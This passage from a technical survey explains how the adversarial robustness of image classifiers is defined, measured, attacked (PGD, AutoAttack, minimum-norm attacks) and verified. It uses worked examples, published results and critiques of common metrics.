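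Model B of the running example shows what happens without independence. Suppose that its two mistakes lie in different classes, so that its predictions are evenly split, as the theorem requires. Now push its two unstable points just across the boundary and leave the other eight alone. A and A* are both 0.8, so the relation gives 0.68, but the true value of Ã is 0.6, because both unstable points were correct. If the two mistakes had been the unstable points instead, A and A* would be unchanged and Ã would be 1.0. In general, for two classes,

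Ã = A(2A* − 1) + (1 − A*) + 2 × [P(right and unchanged) − A × A*].

The term in square brackets is zero only under independence. We have little reason to expect independence in practice, since inputs near the boundary are both easier to misclassify and easier to push across it.

The relation also does not describe a worst-case attack. An attacker has no reason to correct a classifier's mistakes, so the term (1 − A)(1 − A*) disappears. Under independence, robust accuracy would then be accuracy times stability.

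With more than two classes, the relation fails even under independence. Take ten equally common classes and a classifier that guesses at random, and guesses again when the input changes. A, A* and Ã are then all 0.1, but the relation gives 0.82. The proof treats every changed mistake as a correction, whereas with ten classes most changed mistakes become different mistakes. If they spread evenly over the other K − 1 labels, the correct relation for K classes is

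Ã = A × A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*)/(K − 1),

which gives 0.1 for the random guesser.

Liu concludes that higher accuracy lowers Ã whenever A* is below 1/2. After the correction, the threshold is 1/K, so for ten classes the conclusion applies only to perturbations that change more than 90% of the predictions.

### Images that change while the prediction does not

Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations within the usual size limits that change an image's correct label, as judged by people, but not the classifier's prediction. They called these invariance adversarial examples. They used MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved robustness to large perturbations.

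For each of 100 test digits, their program took images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. It then altered the original to look more like that image, while staying within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

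Tramèr and colleagues compared several networks' predictions on the successful alterations with the new human labels. The adversarially trained network in this table was trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | People saw a new digit (program) | People saw a new digit (by hand) | Ordinary network agreed with people | Adversarially trained network agreed |
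|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% | – | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

On unaltered digits, both networks agreed with people 99% of the time. The comparison is fair because the alterations were not tailored to any network, but the figures for a budget of 0.3 come from few images. All the other robust models in the study also did worse than the ordinary network. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with different budgets, those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often.

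The most striking case is a model proved to label at least 87% of the MNIST test set correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered within this limit, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original label, which is no longer right for many of these images.

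With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4 wherever another digit would have a stroke. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class. High robust accuracy at a large budget may therefore result partly from failing to respond to real differences between digits.

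The usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, but some researchers have trained models for 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of that size can turn one class into another, and that even changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people.

A smaller budget does not fully solve the problem, because the right size differs from image to image. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird. The ℓ2 size of this change is about 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier robust to all changes of that size would have to give both images the same label. They also proved that finding a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a measure one could classify any image correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled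 neighbour.

Excessive invariance can go unnoticed because it may not lower test accuracy. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and the dataset contains few of the in-between shapes that would reveal the problem. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well within MNIST, and still does after a perturbation of 0.4, but having many bright pixels does not make a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the robust networks closer to human judgement, though those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

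### Repairs to the definition

One solution is to shrink perturbation regions that would otherwise overlap. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, illustrate the problem with a point of class A at (1, 1) and a point of class B at (2, 1). With a perturbation budget of ε = 1, each point lies in the other's region, so no classifier can be correct everywhere in both regions. Their Voronoi-epsilon region contains only the points that are within ε of an input and closer to it than to any other data point. In the example, the regions stop at the line halfway between the two points. Voronoi-epsilon regions never overlap, however large ε is, and they equal the ordinary regions when ε is less than half the smallest distance between data points.

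The drawback becomes clear when ε grows without limit. Kim and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier by this measure is then the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest data point, and that it is the only one apart from ties. The proof applies to a fixed set of data points and, as they acknowledge, does not cover how well the classifier does on new inputs. Adding data also shrinks the regions, so scores on datasets of different sizes are hard to compare. The repaired measure also still relies on pixel distance. A 3 that someone has turned into a 5 by changing 26 pixels may still be closer to the original 3 than to any other image in the dataset. If so, the measure still counts only "3" as correct.

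Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, instead bring in a reference classifier, such as human vision. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the reference gives the same label before and after the change;
- the classifier agreed with the reference before the change;
- the classifier disagrees with it afterwards.

Only the top row in the table of threes and fives counts towards the new adversarial risk. Ordinary mistakes count towards the ordinary error, and a developer can minimise the ordinary error plus λ times the new adversarial risk. A Bayes optimal classifier returns the most probable label at every input and so has the lowest possible error. Suggala and colleagues prove that if the reference classifier is Bayes optimal, every classifier that minimises this sum is also Bayes optimal, whatever the value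 of λ, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this idealised setting.

With the usual definition, the same result holds only under a margin condition, which requires the best classifier's label to stay the same within ε of practically every input. To illustrate this, Suggala and colleagues generated points in two squares separated by a gap of 2 and gave 30% of the points in each square the other square's label, so no classifier can have an error below 0.3. Training with the usual definition reached 0.3 for every budget up to 1, half the width of the gap, but the error could rise with larger budgets.

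The weakness of this repair is that it depends on a reference classifier. Human vision isn't available as a function that a computer can call millions of times. If the reference is not Bayes optimal, the two parts of the total are minimised by different classifiers, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Ordinary training also remains unsafe under the new definition. In one of Suggala and colleagues' constructions, a classifier has an error within 0.02 of the lowest possible but an adversarial risk of at least 0.95.

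Pang and colleagues (2022) proposed the self-consistent robust error, which uses probabilities instead of single labels. At each altered input, it compares the model's label probabilities with the true probabilities at that same input, and it takes the largest discrepancy in the region. A model that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere has an error of zero, so the same model is best for accuracy and robustness. Nobody knows the true probabilities at altered inputs, so Pang and colleagues measured the discrepancy with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The new error then differs from the usual robust error, measured with the same distance, by at most an amount that does not depend on the model. The usual error is therefore a workable substitute when the true probabilities hardly vary within a region, but a poor one for large perturbations, where the new definition matters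 most.

### Robust models and human categories

Suggala and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained network could stand in for the reference classifier. More recent evidence gives reason to doubt that an adversarially robust network would be a good choice. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the four disagreed. One might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

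Each classifier agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched those people's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers' figures have to average about 50%, because the two models in a pair always give opposite answers and exactly one of them matches each person's choice. But one classifier could still have done clearly better than the others, and none did. In simulations, a model that shared people's categories would have agreed with them at least 85% of the time, even on pictures designed to target it.

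Pictures designed to make other models disagree are a less severe test of a classifier. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional robust classifiers on all the pictures. On average, the classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree significantly more with people.

These results are consistent with the classifiers' measured robust accuracy, which covers only ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 to real photographs. The generated pictures lie outside that range, where adversarial training does not directly teach a model the right label. The study tested no ordinarily trained classifiers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings a model's categories closer to human ones. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that it can. When researchers made images on which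 a robust and a non-robust model disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

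## Distance to the nearest adversarial example

Robust accuracy records only whether the classifier passes or fails on an input at one budget. At ε = 0.1, model A fails on the point that a perturbation of 0.02 can push into an error, and equally on the point where that takes 0.07. The adversarial distance keeps the difference. For an input x with true label y, it is the solution of a constrained minimisation:

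adversarial distance = smallest ‖r‖ such that g(x + r) ≠ y.

The altered input must also be valid. For images, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) requires every value of x + r to stay between 0 and 1.

The prediction-change distance uses the condition g(x + r) ≠ g(x) instead of g(x + r) ≠ y. The two distances differ only on inputs that the classifier mislabels, where r = 0 already satisfies g(x + r) ≠ y. For example, Model B's two mistakes have an adversarial distance of 0 and a prediction-change distance of 0.25.

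A classifier is correct everywhere within ε of an input exactly when the adversarial distance exceeds ε, because that distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. This counts a point exactly on the boundary as an error, as Fawzi and colleagues also do. Robust accuracy at budget ε is therefore the share of test inputs whose adversarial distance exceeds ε. If the budget in the running example rises from 0.1 to 0.2, A's robust accuracy stays at 0.3 but B's falls from 0.6 to 0.

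Scionis and colleagues use distances in this way to evaluate image classifiers at many budgets under four norms. For neural networks, the usual search algorithms find only an upper limit on each distance, because they may miss a smaller perturbation. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an exact method for groups of decision trees, but this method can be very slow on large models.

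### The formula for linear classifiers

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score w·x + b and chooses the class by the score's sign. To change the class, a perturbation has to move the score by at least |w·x + b|. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a perturbation of ℓp size ε can move the score by at most ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ℓq is called the dual of ℓp. ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's. Setting ε‖w‖q equal to |w·x + b| gives

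distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q.

Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1). The score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest weight: 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, −1.25) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) |

All three perturbations bring the score to zero. Under ℓ2, the input moves straight towards the boundary. Under ℓ∞, both numbers change by the full amount, and under ℓ1, only the number with the larger weight changes.

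In the toy task with bright lines, where all 25 weights are 1, the ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 0.25/5 = 0.05.

With more than two classes, there is a separate boundary between the predicted class and each of the others. For a linear classifier, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calculates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap in score by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights, and takes the smallest. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, if the runner-up trails by 1 and its weights differ from the predicted class's by 0.5 in the dual norm, it is 2 away, while a class that trails by 2 is 0.5 away if its weights differ by 4. Neural networks are not linear, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly to a linear approximation.

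### Summaries of a whole test set

Researchers compare models by summarizing the distances on a test set in one or two numbers. Which model ranks higher can depend on the summary they choose.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean adversarial distance, correct points only | 0.163 | 0.118 | infinite |
| Median adversarial distance, correct points only | 0.06 | 0.12 | infinite |
| Mean adversarial distance, all points | 0.147 | 0.094 | infinite |
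| Median adversarial distance, all points | 0.055 | 0.115 | undefined |
| Mean prediction-change distance, all points | 0.148 | 0.144 | infinite |
| Adversarial frequency at ε = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Adversarial severity at ε = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.085 | undefined |

A does better than B on every mean, but B does better on the medians, the frequency and the severity. A's means are high because three of its points are very far from the boundary. The mean prediction-change distances are almost equal because B's two mistakes each add 0.25 to its total.

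Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate the smallest ℓ2 distance each input must move to change the network's prediction, divide it by the input's norm, ‖x‖, and average the results. This relative distance was 0.20 for a small network on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.023 for a network with an error of 11.5% and 0.030 for one with an error of 22.6%, so the less accurate network had the larger distance. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet photographs, it was 0.0019, which means that a change of about 0.2% of an image's norm was enough, on average, to change the label.

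The ratio is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, but it depends on where zero lies. Subtracting the average image from every input, a common preparation step, changes ‖x‖ but not the perturbation. A bright photograph also gets a lower ratio than a dark one at the same distance from its nearest adversarial example.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines adversarial frequency and adversarial severity. Frequency is the share of inputs with a prediction-change distance of at most ε, which equals 1 − stability. Severity is the mean distance among those inputs, so, confusingly, a smaller number means a more severe problem. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of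 neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses "adversarial severity" for the mean distance over all inputs, so severity figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Severity can get worse when a model improves. If model B's distance of 0.09 rose to 0.11, its frequency would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. But only the point at 0.08 would remain within the budget, so the severity figure would fall from 0.085 to 0.08.

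Bastani and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed on real networks. They further trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples found by either an older search algorithm or their own. They then measured each network with both algorithms, setting ε to 20/255.

| Source of the extra training examples | Frequency, older search | Severity, older search | Frequency, new search | Severity, new search |
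|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32% | 11.9 | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Older search | 0.99% | 10.9 | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| New search | 1.12% | 12.2 | 5.03% | 11.7 |

Of the two retrained networks, the one trained on the older search's examples has the lower frequency but the worse severity when both are measured with that search. Both comparisons reverse under the new search. The new search finds several times as many adversarial examples on every network, so its frequencies are closer to the true ones. The older search's frequencies make the network trained on its examples look more robust than it is.

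### Infinite distances

Model C has an infinite adversarial distance on its five correct points and a distance of zero on its five mistakes. Its mean distance is infinite with or without the mistakes, so ranking models by mean distance puts this useless model first. The median over all ten points has no definite value because the middle two distances are zero and infinity.

One remedy is to cap the distances before averaging them, which gives the area under the robustness curve up to the cap. The result depends on the cap:

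| Cap | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.250 |

B ranks above C with a cap of 0.1, but C ranks above B with the larger caps. The choice of cap therefore needs the same justification as the choice of budget, which is that the true label should stay the same up to that distance.

Implausibly large averages also occur in published results. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) studied a model that scores a photograph of a bird from 0 to 1 on each of 312 attributes, such as a curved beak. A linear classifier then uses the scores to choose one of 15 species. Sridhar calculated distances in the space of these scores, using formulas for linear classifiers, and added a term to the training objective that rewards large distances. As the weight on this term rose from 0 to 0.1 and then to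 0.3, the average distance rose from 0.46 to about 4,250 and then to 49 million, while accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.6% and then to 54.9%.

Two sets of 312 such scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A model that identifies more than half of the birds correctly must use several labels, so every set of scores is within 17.7 of one with a different label. The huge averages therefore cannot be distances to the nearest change of label. One possible cause is that Sridhar's attack can solve for a perturbation that brings all the other species level with a chosen one, which generally takes a larger change than altering the label does.

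### Objections to average distances

A few distant points can dominate a mean. Three of model A's nine correct points contribute 1.20 of the total distance of 1.47. If the farthest point moved from 0.50 to 5.00, A's mean over correct points would rise from 0.163 to 0.663, although the model would be no safer against small perturbations. The median avoids this problem but can stay the same when the most fragile inputs get worse. A's median over correct points would still be 0.06 if its four smallest distances shrank almost to zero.

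Leaving errors out of the mean distance rewards a model for failing on hard inputs. Suppose model B misclassified its two most fragile correct points, at distances 0.08 and 0.09. Its accuracy would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, but its mean over correct points would rise from 0.118 to 0.128. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* instead assigns errors a distance of zero. The two new errors would then correctly lower B's mean over all points from 0.094 to 0.077.

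Distances also depend on the norm and the scale of the inputs. Multiplying all pixel values by 255 multiplies the distances by 255. Training that improves robustness in one norm may reduce it in another. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier training method for groups of decision trees made them more robust to ℓ0 changes but noticeably less robust to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes.

Fawzi and colleagues argue that no norm is best for every task. ℓ∞ probably suits handwritten digits better than ℓ2, because the pixels are almost all black or white and turning one digit into another requires large changes to some of them. But they also drew pale pictures of a basketball, a football and an umbrella, any two of which differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 would therefore be enough to turn one object into another.

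Some inputs naturally lie close to a boundary, so we should expect smaller distances for them. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* proposes dividing each distance by a measure of how easy the input is, −log(exp(loss) − 1), where loss is the classifier's loss on that input. For two-class logistic regression, which turns the linear score w·x + b into a probability, this measure equals |w·x + b| on every correctly classified input. The ratio is then 1/‖w‖ for all such inputs, so the robustness score no longer depends on whether the test set contains easy or hard examples.

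The corrected score has its own drawback, because it partly measures the classifier's confidence. Doubling w and b halves the score, even though every prediction and every distance stays the same and only the probabilities become more extreme.

### Limits set by the separation of the classes

The distance to the nearest adversarial example varies between tasks, as it does between inputs. Fawzi and colleagues proved upper limits on the mean ℓ2 distance needed to change a classifier's prediction, and these limits hold however the classifier was trained.

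For linear classifiers, the limit follows from the distance formula. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and the classifier makes no mistakes. Each distance is then the score divided by ‖w‖, with the sign reversed for the negative class. When these are averaged over both classes, b cancels out and the result is ½ w·(m₁ − m₂)/‖w‖, where m₁ and m₂ are the average inputs of the two classes. Therefore

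mean distance ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖.

If b is zero, no input has a norm greater than M, and the classifier has error rate R, the limit on the mean distance rises by 2MR. A linear classifier can therefore have a large mean distance only if the class averages are far apart or it makes many mistakes.

In the line task, the two average images differ by 0.02 in each of the 25 pixels, so the limit is ½ × 0.02 × √25 = 0.05. The classifier that adds up the pixels reaches this distance, and no other error-free linear classifier can exceed it.

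A quadratic classifier can do much better, because it uses products of pairs of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues give one for 2 × 2-pixel images that multiplies the two differences between diagonally opposite pixels. The result is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one, and adding the same amount to every pixel does not change it. This classifier's mean distance is 0.71, compared with at most 0.02 for an error-free linear classifier when the brightness shift is 0.01. The limit for quadratic classifiers depends on how far the average products of pixel pairs differ between the classes, and here it is about 2, which is far from tight.

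They also trained several classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 photographs. They scaled all images to an ℓ2 norm of 1. The table gives the test error and the estimated mean distance on the training images.

| Classifier | Digits: error | Digits: distance | Photographs: error | Photographs: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
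| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Radial basis function (the most flexible) | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

Fawzi and colleagues compare the distance to the nearest adversarial example with the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class, which is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. On the digits, the more flexible classifiers are both more accurate and more robust, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict there. On the photographs, all the distances to adversarial examples are small compared with 0.39.

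Fawzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are not flexible enough for the task. The results for deep networks only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, a two-layer network was clearly more robust than a one-layer network with similar error, but a third layer made little difference. GoogLeNet is far more flexible than any classifier in the table, yet its relative distance is only 0.0019.

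### Random noise and high-dimensional class regions

The distance formula also shows how much larger a random perturbation has to be than an adversarial one to change the prediction. Fawzi and colleagues measured the size at which 1% of random perturbations change the prediction. For a linear classifier, they proved that this size exceeds the adversarial distance by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of values in the input. A random perturbation in many dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, so its component towards the boundary exceeds 2.33/√d of its length in only 1% of cases. The factor is therefore about √d/2.33, which is 12 for a digit of 784 pixels and 24 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

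The measurements agree well with this. For the linear classifiers in the table, the random perturbations had to reach a size of 0.97 on the digits and 0.94 on the photographs, about 12 and 24 times the adversarial distances.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use distance to look for the cause of adversarial examples in neural networks. For each class, they study the region of image space where a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these regions extend in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in only about 20.

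A region that extends in nearly every direction is close to almost any point. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, each dimension in which the region has no extent adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. The squared distance is about 500 for a region of few dimensions and about 50 for one that extends in all dimensions. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that robust accuracy and the distance from an image to a class region were both greater in networks whose regions had fewer dimensions. This is a correlation among existing networks, so it doesn't show that reducing the dimension of the regions would by itself make a network more robust.

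## Computing the metrics on a test set

The exact distances are known in the running example but not for a real network, so an evaluator has to bound robust accuracy from above and below. The share of inputs that survive an attack is an upper bound because the attack can miss adversarial examples, as Salvatore and colleagues note. The share that a verifier certifies is a lower bound because an input on which it returns no answer may also be robust.

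Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs. An attack produces an error on 400 of them, including those that the classifier mislabels without any alteration. A verifier proves that the classifier labels 450 others correctly throughout their perturbation regions. On the remaining 150, the attack finds no error and the verifier returns no answer. Robust accuracy is therefore at least 450/1,000 = 0.45 and at most 600/1,000 = 0.60. For the same model, a paper that used only the attack would report 0.60, and a paper that used only the verifier would report 0.45.

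A paper's wording may not make clear which limit it reports. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", whereas most papers use "empirical" for the result of an attack.

The same logic applies to distances. An attack gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance, and a proof that the classifier predicts the true label everywhere within some radius gives a lower bound. Bounds for stability work the same way, with the original prediction in place of the true label.

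### Searching within a fixed budget

The standard attack for a fixed budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, it climbs: it looks for the point in the region where the classifier's loss is highest. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation region.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
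3. Move every colour value by a small step, say 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the region back to the region's edge, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
5. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a set number of steps, and then perhaps start again from another random point.

For example, if the attack starts a colour value of 128 at 131 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 133, then 135, then 137, which the projection cuts back to 136.

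The result depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice of any of them makes a model look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to take these choices away from the evaluator. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising, returning each time to the best point so far;
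- the same search with a different loss, aimed at each of the most likely wrong classes in turn;
- a search for the smallest perturbation that reaches a given wrong class, which succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget;
- Square Attack, which changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps each change that helps, without using gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Together, the attacks can break more inputs than any one of them does alone. For example, if two attacks each break 380 inputs and have 360 of these in common, together they break 400. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its public ranking.

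### Attacks that fail for the wrong reasons

PGD needs a useful gradient, and a classifier can lack one without being robust. If a network's score for the true class leads the others by 5, the probability of a wrong class is around e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the gradient shows which changes to the input would raise it. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no label and no distance to the boundary, but it lowers that probability to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD never moves from its starting point.

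Something similar happened with defensive distillation, an early defence whose training procedure inflated the scores. It had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that used the scores instead of the probabilities, and these succeeded on every image they tried. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on unhelpful gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

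AutoAttack's second part guards against inflated scores because its loss divides the true class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and this ratio stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 100. The gradient-free part guards against other kinds of useless gradient. In the extreme case of a decision tree, the output is flat except at the thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and every correct prediction would count as robust under PGD.

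Evaluators can also look for results that make no sense. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, and more steps or restarts should not make an attack much weaker. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misleading. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image grey, so true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%, and an attack that leaves measured accuracy at 40% has failed.

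Even when all these checks pass, the attack may overestimate the model's robustness. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so it can miss a weakness that only an attack designed for that defence would exploit.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack searches for the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification, without a fixed budget. DDN, one of the most effective for the ℓ2 norm, uses the gradient at each step to adjust the perturbation's direction, then rescales the perturbation to a target length. If the resulting label is wrong, DDN records the perturbation and shortens the target by 5%. If the label is still right, it lengthens the target by 5%. The search therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary, and DDN returns the shortest perturbation it recorded.

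An evaluator can also run PGD repeatedly with different budgets. If PGD succeeds at 0.2 and 0.1, fails at 0.05 and succeeds at 0.075, the adversarial distance is at most 0.075. The failure at 0.05 suggests that the distance is larger than 0.05 but does not prove it.

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy at every budget. However, a weak attack can distort a comparison between models by inflating the robust accuracy of one more than the other. Suppose an attack on the running example always finds perturbations 30% larger than necessary. At ε = 0.1, model A's robust accuracy is still correctly measured as 0.3, because its six fragile points appear to lie at distances of up to 0.091. Model B's points at 0.08 and 0.09 appear to lie at 0.104 and 0.117, so its robust accuracy is measured as 0.8 instead of 0.6.

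### Comparing attacks

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, set out to measure the quality of attacks on a common scale. For each test image they took the smallest adversarial perturbation that any of their attacks had found, and they treated these results as coming from a single ideal attack. They then compared each real attack with the ideal one, using the area under the robustness curve:

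optimality = (accuracy × ε₀ − area with this attack) / (accuracy × ε₀ − area with the ideal attack).

Here ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack brings robust accuracy to zero. An attack that matches the ideal one scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. An attack's overall score is its average over several models.

For model B, ε₀ is 0.15 and the true area is 0.094. The attack that overestimates every distance by 30% gives an area of 0.111, so its optimality is (0.120 − 0.111)/(0.120 − 0.094), or about 0.33. On model A the same attack scores 0.91, because A's few large distances raise ε₀ to 0.5 and small errors on the fragile points then have little effect on the score. Scores from different collections of models are therefore hard to compare, and a high score does not guarantee accurate results at small budgets.

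Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and, with fewer implementations, on four ImageNet models. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Only a few attacks came close to the ideal. These are some of their average scores on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Norm | Attack | Optimality |
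|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted adaptive PGD (as in AutoAttack) | 97.6 |
| ℓ∞ | Single-step attack | 62.9 |

The single-step attack is the method that turned the panda into a gibbon. No attack reached 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several.

The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. Adaptive PGD for the ℓ1 norm scored 90.9% in its original code but only about 26% in the popular ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of restarting the search five times, which uses up the allowance before the attack has tried smaller budgets. With a larger allowance, the gap might shrink. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored lower, at 39.1% against 97% for a library that uses a different loss by default.

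They also tested each attack with no limit on the perturbation, a setting in which every attack should succeed. One library's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only about 40% of the CIFAR-10 images. An evaluator who relied on it would have mistaken the software's failures for robustness in the models.

The ideal attack is only the best of those tested. If all of them miss a smaller perturbation, the index does not reflect it, so even an attack that scores near 100% gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

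### Proofs with intervals

To prove that a label holds throughout a region, a verifier must cover infinitely many inputs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of ways to assess neural networks, lists solvers, optimisation and abstract interpretation as methods for such proofs. Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of values each step of a calculation can produce with a simpler set that contains it, such as an interval.

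A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7.

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. The network returns the correct label as long as the margin is positive. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the margin is 0.3. With an ℓ∞ budget, the verifier works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn:

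| Quantity | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| margin | 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.5 |

At ε = 0.05 the margin is always positive, which proves that the label holds. At ε = 0.1 the lower bound on the margin is −0.1, so the verifier returns no answer. The label still holds, because the true minimum of the margin is 0.1. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs when x₁ + x₂ = 0.8, with the highest h₂, which occurs when x₁ + x₂ = 1.2, and no input can satisfy both. The true adversarial distance is 0.15, but intervals cannot prove that the label holds beyond ε = 0.075.

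*From Approximation to Emergence* states that in all such methods, the larger set may include values that no real input produces, but it must include every value that a real input does produce. Proofs based on the larger set are then valid, and imprecision can only leave some questions undecided.

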